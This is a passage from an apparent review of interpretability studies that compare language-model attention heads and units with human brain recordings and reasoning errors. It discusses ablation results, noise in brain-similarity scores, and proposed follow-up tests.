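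### Noise, backup heads and unequal tasks

The near-zero correlation could mean that brain-like heads contribute little to the reasoning, or that the brain score is too noisy to identify them. Eight patterns form only 28 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a head would need a score of about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level, and about 128 of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads would exceed that by chance. The match between the same recordings and whole layers was not significant either.

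Noise lowers a correlation in a predictable way. Suppose brain similarity and effect on the answer have a moderate true correlation of 0.3, and their scores have reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 respectively. The expected correlation is then 0.3 × √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.07, close to the highest value in the study. Noise would lower it to the study's average of 0.017 only if the brain score's reliability were about 0.005, which would make the brain scores almost pure noise. That is hard to rule out with this target, and the 17 models don't help much because the researchers compared all of them with the same recordings. Building one target from half of the participants and another from the other half would show whether both pick out the same heads.

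Backup heads are a less convincing explanation. If a second head supplies the same information, removing the first will seem harmless. But this can happen in all three orders of removal, so it explains the difference between them only if brain-similar heads have more backups than the others. Removing hundreds of heads at once also removes many of the backups.

A difference between the tasks may matter more. People had to work out the pattern from a single row, while models first saw three solved rows with the same pattern. If the eighth word repeated the fourth in every example, a model could copy the fourth word without representing the rest of the pattern. The heads with the largest effect may carry this kind of rule from the examples. A comparison without solved examples would be fairer, although some models might then do too badly to study. The researchers also recorded the EEG while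 people were looking at the icons, but took the heads' outputs from the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

The models also had to answer immediately, in an unusual format. For Llama-3.3-70B, adding the standard chat format raised accuracy on multiple-choice symbol rows from 33.5% to 80.5%. A model that can write out its steps may rely on different heads.

### Evidence that brain-like units matter

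In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found units that were both brain-like and necessary. A unit is one of the numbers in a layer's output. Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by comparing brain activity for sentences with brain activity for strings of made-up words. The researchers did the same with models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings, and picked the units that responded most strongly to sentences.

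The researchers show how five of the models continued "The quick brown fox" after losing their "language units", the 1% of units that responded most strongly to language. None of the five could finish the sentence, and one wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Models that lost random units instead usually still finished it normally. Removing even 0.125% of units, again the most responsive ones, clearly lowered the average scores of ten models on three sets of language tests. The language units also predicted recordings from people's language networks better than random units did, but only when the researchers used a small share of the units.

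These results are compatible with the head study, because AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by their response to language, not by their similarity to the brain. Units that process language could easily be both necessary for language tasks and similar to the brain's language network, but that doesn't mean brain similarity would have been a good way to find them. The method also worked less well beyond language, identifying specialised reasoning units in only three of the ten models and specialised social units in only four.

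*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) found further problems in 11 language models and five models that also process images. Removing the least active units sometimes did more damage than removing the most active ones. Removing units selected for mathematics often affected reasoning about other people's minds more than removing the units selected for that kind of reasoning. How strongly a unit responds to a task is evidently an unreliable guide to whether the model needs that unit for the task.

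Choosing units by their effect on the answer seems to work better. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of inputs that differed only slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect and replaced their values with those from the other member of the pair. Neurons here are single numbers in a different part of the layer from the attention heads. The table shows how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

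| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This helps explain why the two earlier results can both be true. If language and reasoning depend on mostly different neurons, brain-like language units can be essential for language without contributing much to solving a pattern puzzle. The four groups of tasks correspond to different networks in the human brain, but Han and colleagues did not compare the neurons with brain recordings. Their study shows that models divide up the tasks as people do, but not that a model's formal-reasoning neurons work like the corresponding brain regions.

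Merlin and Toneva tried a more direct test in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They trained three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, to keep predicting words while making their representations useless for predicting fMRI recordings. As a control, they trained other copies the same way, but with the scans shuffled. On more than 200 language datasets, the control copies did better overall. For GPT-2, the difference was not significant with one set of recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other. Averaged over models and recordings, the difference between the control copies and the others was not significant for any single area of language, including reasoning.

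The experiment changes the whole model, so it can't identify which heads or units matter. It is also unclear whether similarity to the brain made the difference. Real scans contain information about simple features, such as word length, and training against them may remove that information from the model. Shuffled scans give the training much less to remove. A useful comparison would be a model that has lost equally prominent information unrelated to the brain. The experiment also measured performance with a classifier trained on each model's representations, which shows what information is available rather than how the model itself would answer.

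### Heads behind human-like errors

Researchers can also ask which heads make a model's errors resemble people's, without brain recordings. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. People answered 71% correctly on average. In a follow-up set, they changed only one object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% correctly answered that the stew would get colder.

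Many of the problems that were difficult for people were also difficult for models. Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, matched people best, although its average accuracy was only 61%. Its average scores on the 22 kinds of problem had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate, at 90% and 87%, but matched people less well.

A second group of participants retried the problems they had got wrong and tended to repeat their errors, so inattention can't explain every error. But some of these answers may be reasonable interpretations. A reader who assumes that the stove is in the story for a reason will probably infer that Ali is heating the stew. In the study by Morosi and colleagues, people readily went beyond the literal words.

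To find the heads responsible, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote two kinds of variant for each problem. For "The painting is North of Ali", an abstraction variant changes "North" to "South", which changes the right answer, while a content variant changes "painting" to "mountain", which leaves the answer the same. They estimated how much the model's answer would shift if a head's output came from each variant instead. If the content variants mattered more, they called the head content-sensitive, and otherwise abstraction-sensitive. They then removed increasing numbers of each kind of head.

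The table compares how the models did without their content-sensitive heads and without the same number of other heads. The match with people is measured as a correlation. Accuracy is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, so a fall of 0.26 lowers the odds of the right answer by nearly a quarter.

| Removing content-sensitive heads, compared with | Gemma 4 12B | 15 models together |
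|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-sensitive heads: match with people | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Random heads: match with people | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Abstraction-sensitive heads: accuracy | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| Random heads: accuracy | +0.65 | −0.26 |

Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match with people about as much as removing random heads (first two rows). Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads lowered both accuracy and the match with people, so general damage could explain part of the lower match. In Gemma, accuracy was higher after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing random heads, but the match with people still fell more. That is better evidence that these particular heads produce the human-like pattern of errors. But content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so location could again explain some of the difference.

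The result also depends on how the researchers measured the match, which was a correlation reflecting which problems are harder than others. A head that distinguishes North from South could help about equally on all the problems about directions. Removing it would lower accuracy without changing which problems are harder. So the finding is good evidence that content produces the human-like differences between problems, but it doesn't show that abstract knowledge plays little part in solving them. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that both models and people can represent abstract structure. They also suggest that people, like the models, reason largely by matching patterns. That suggestion rests on the similarity in behaviour, since they could remove heads only from the models.

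### Missing information and unused information

When a model's answers differ from people's, the model may lack a piece of information, or it may have the information and not use it. Both can produce the same answers, but evidence from individual heads can tell them apart. In the study by Morosi and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B treated almost every "if" as "only if", which is right for the offer to pay for mowing the lawn and wrong for the pizza in the oven. A researcher could test whether each head distinguishes the two kinds of sentence in new examples, and separately measure the head's effect on the answer. If some heads distinguish them reliably but have almost no effect, the model has the information and doesn't use it. If no head or layer distinguishes them, the model probably lacks the information.

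Patching could then test the first explanation. If strengthening the output of those heads made Llama answer the pizza questions as people do, without changing its answers about the lawn, unused information would be a likely cause of the gap. The researcher should select the heads on one set of questions and test them on another, with random heads from the same layers as a control. This test doesn't require brain recordings, and the results from Pinier and colleagues suggest they would be a poor way to choose the heads.

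No comparable test exists for healthy people. The nearest evidence comes from patients with damage confined to the language areas. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that these patients have serious difficulty with language but can largely still do arithmetic and reason. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they disrupted language neurons, but brain damage affects whole regions and can't show which computation a person uses on a particular problem. So although removing heads can explain a model's answers, researchers still have to explain human answers using behaviour and brain recordings.
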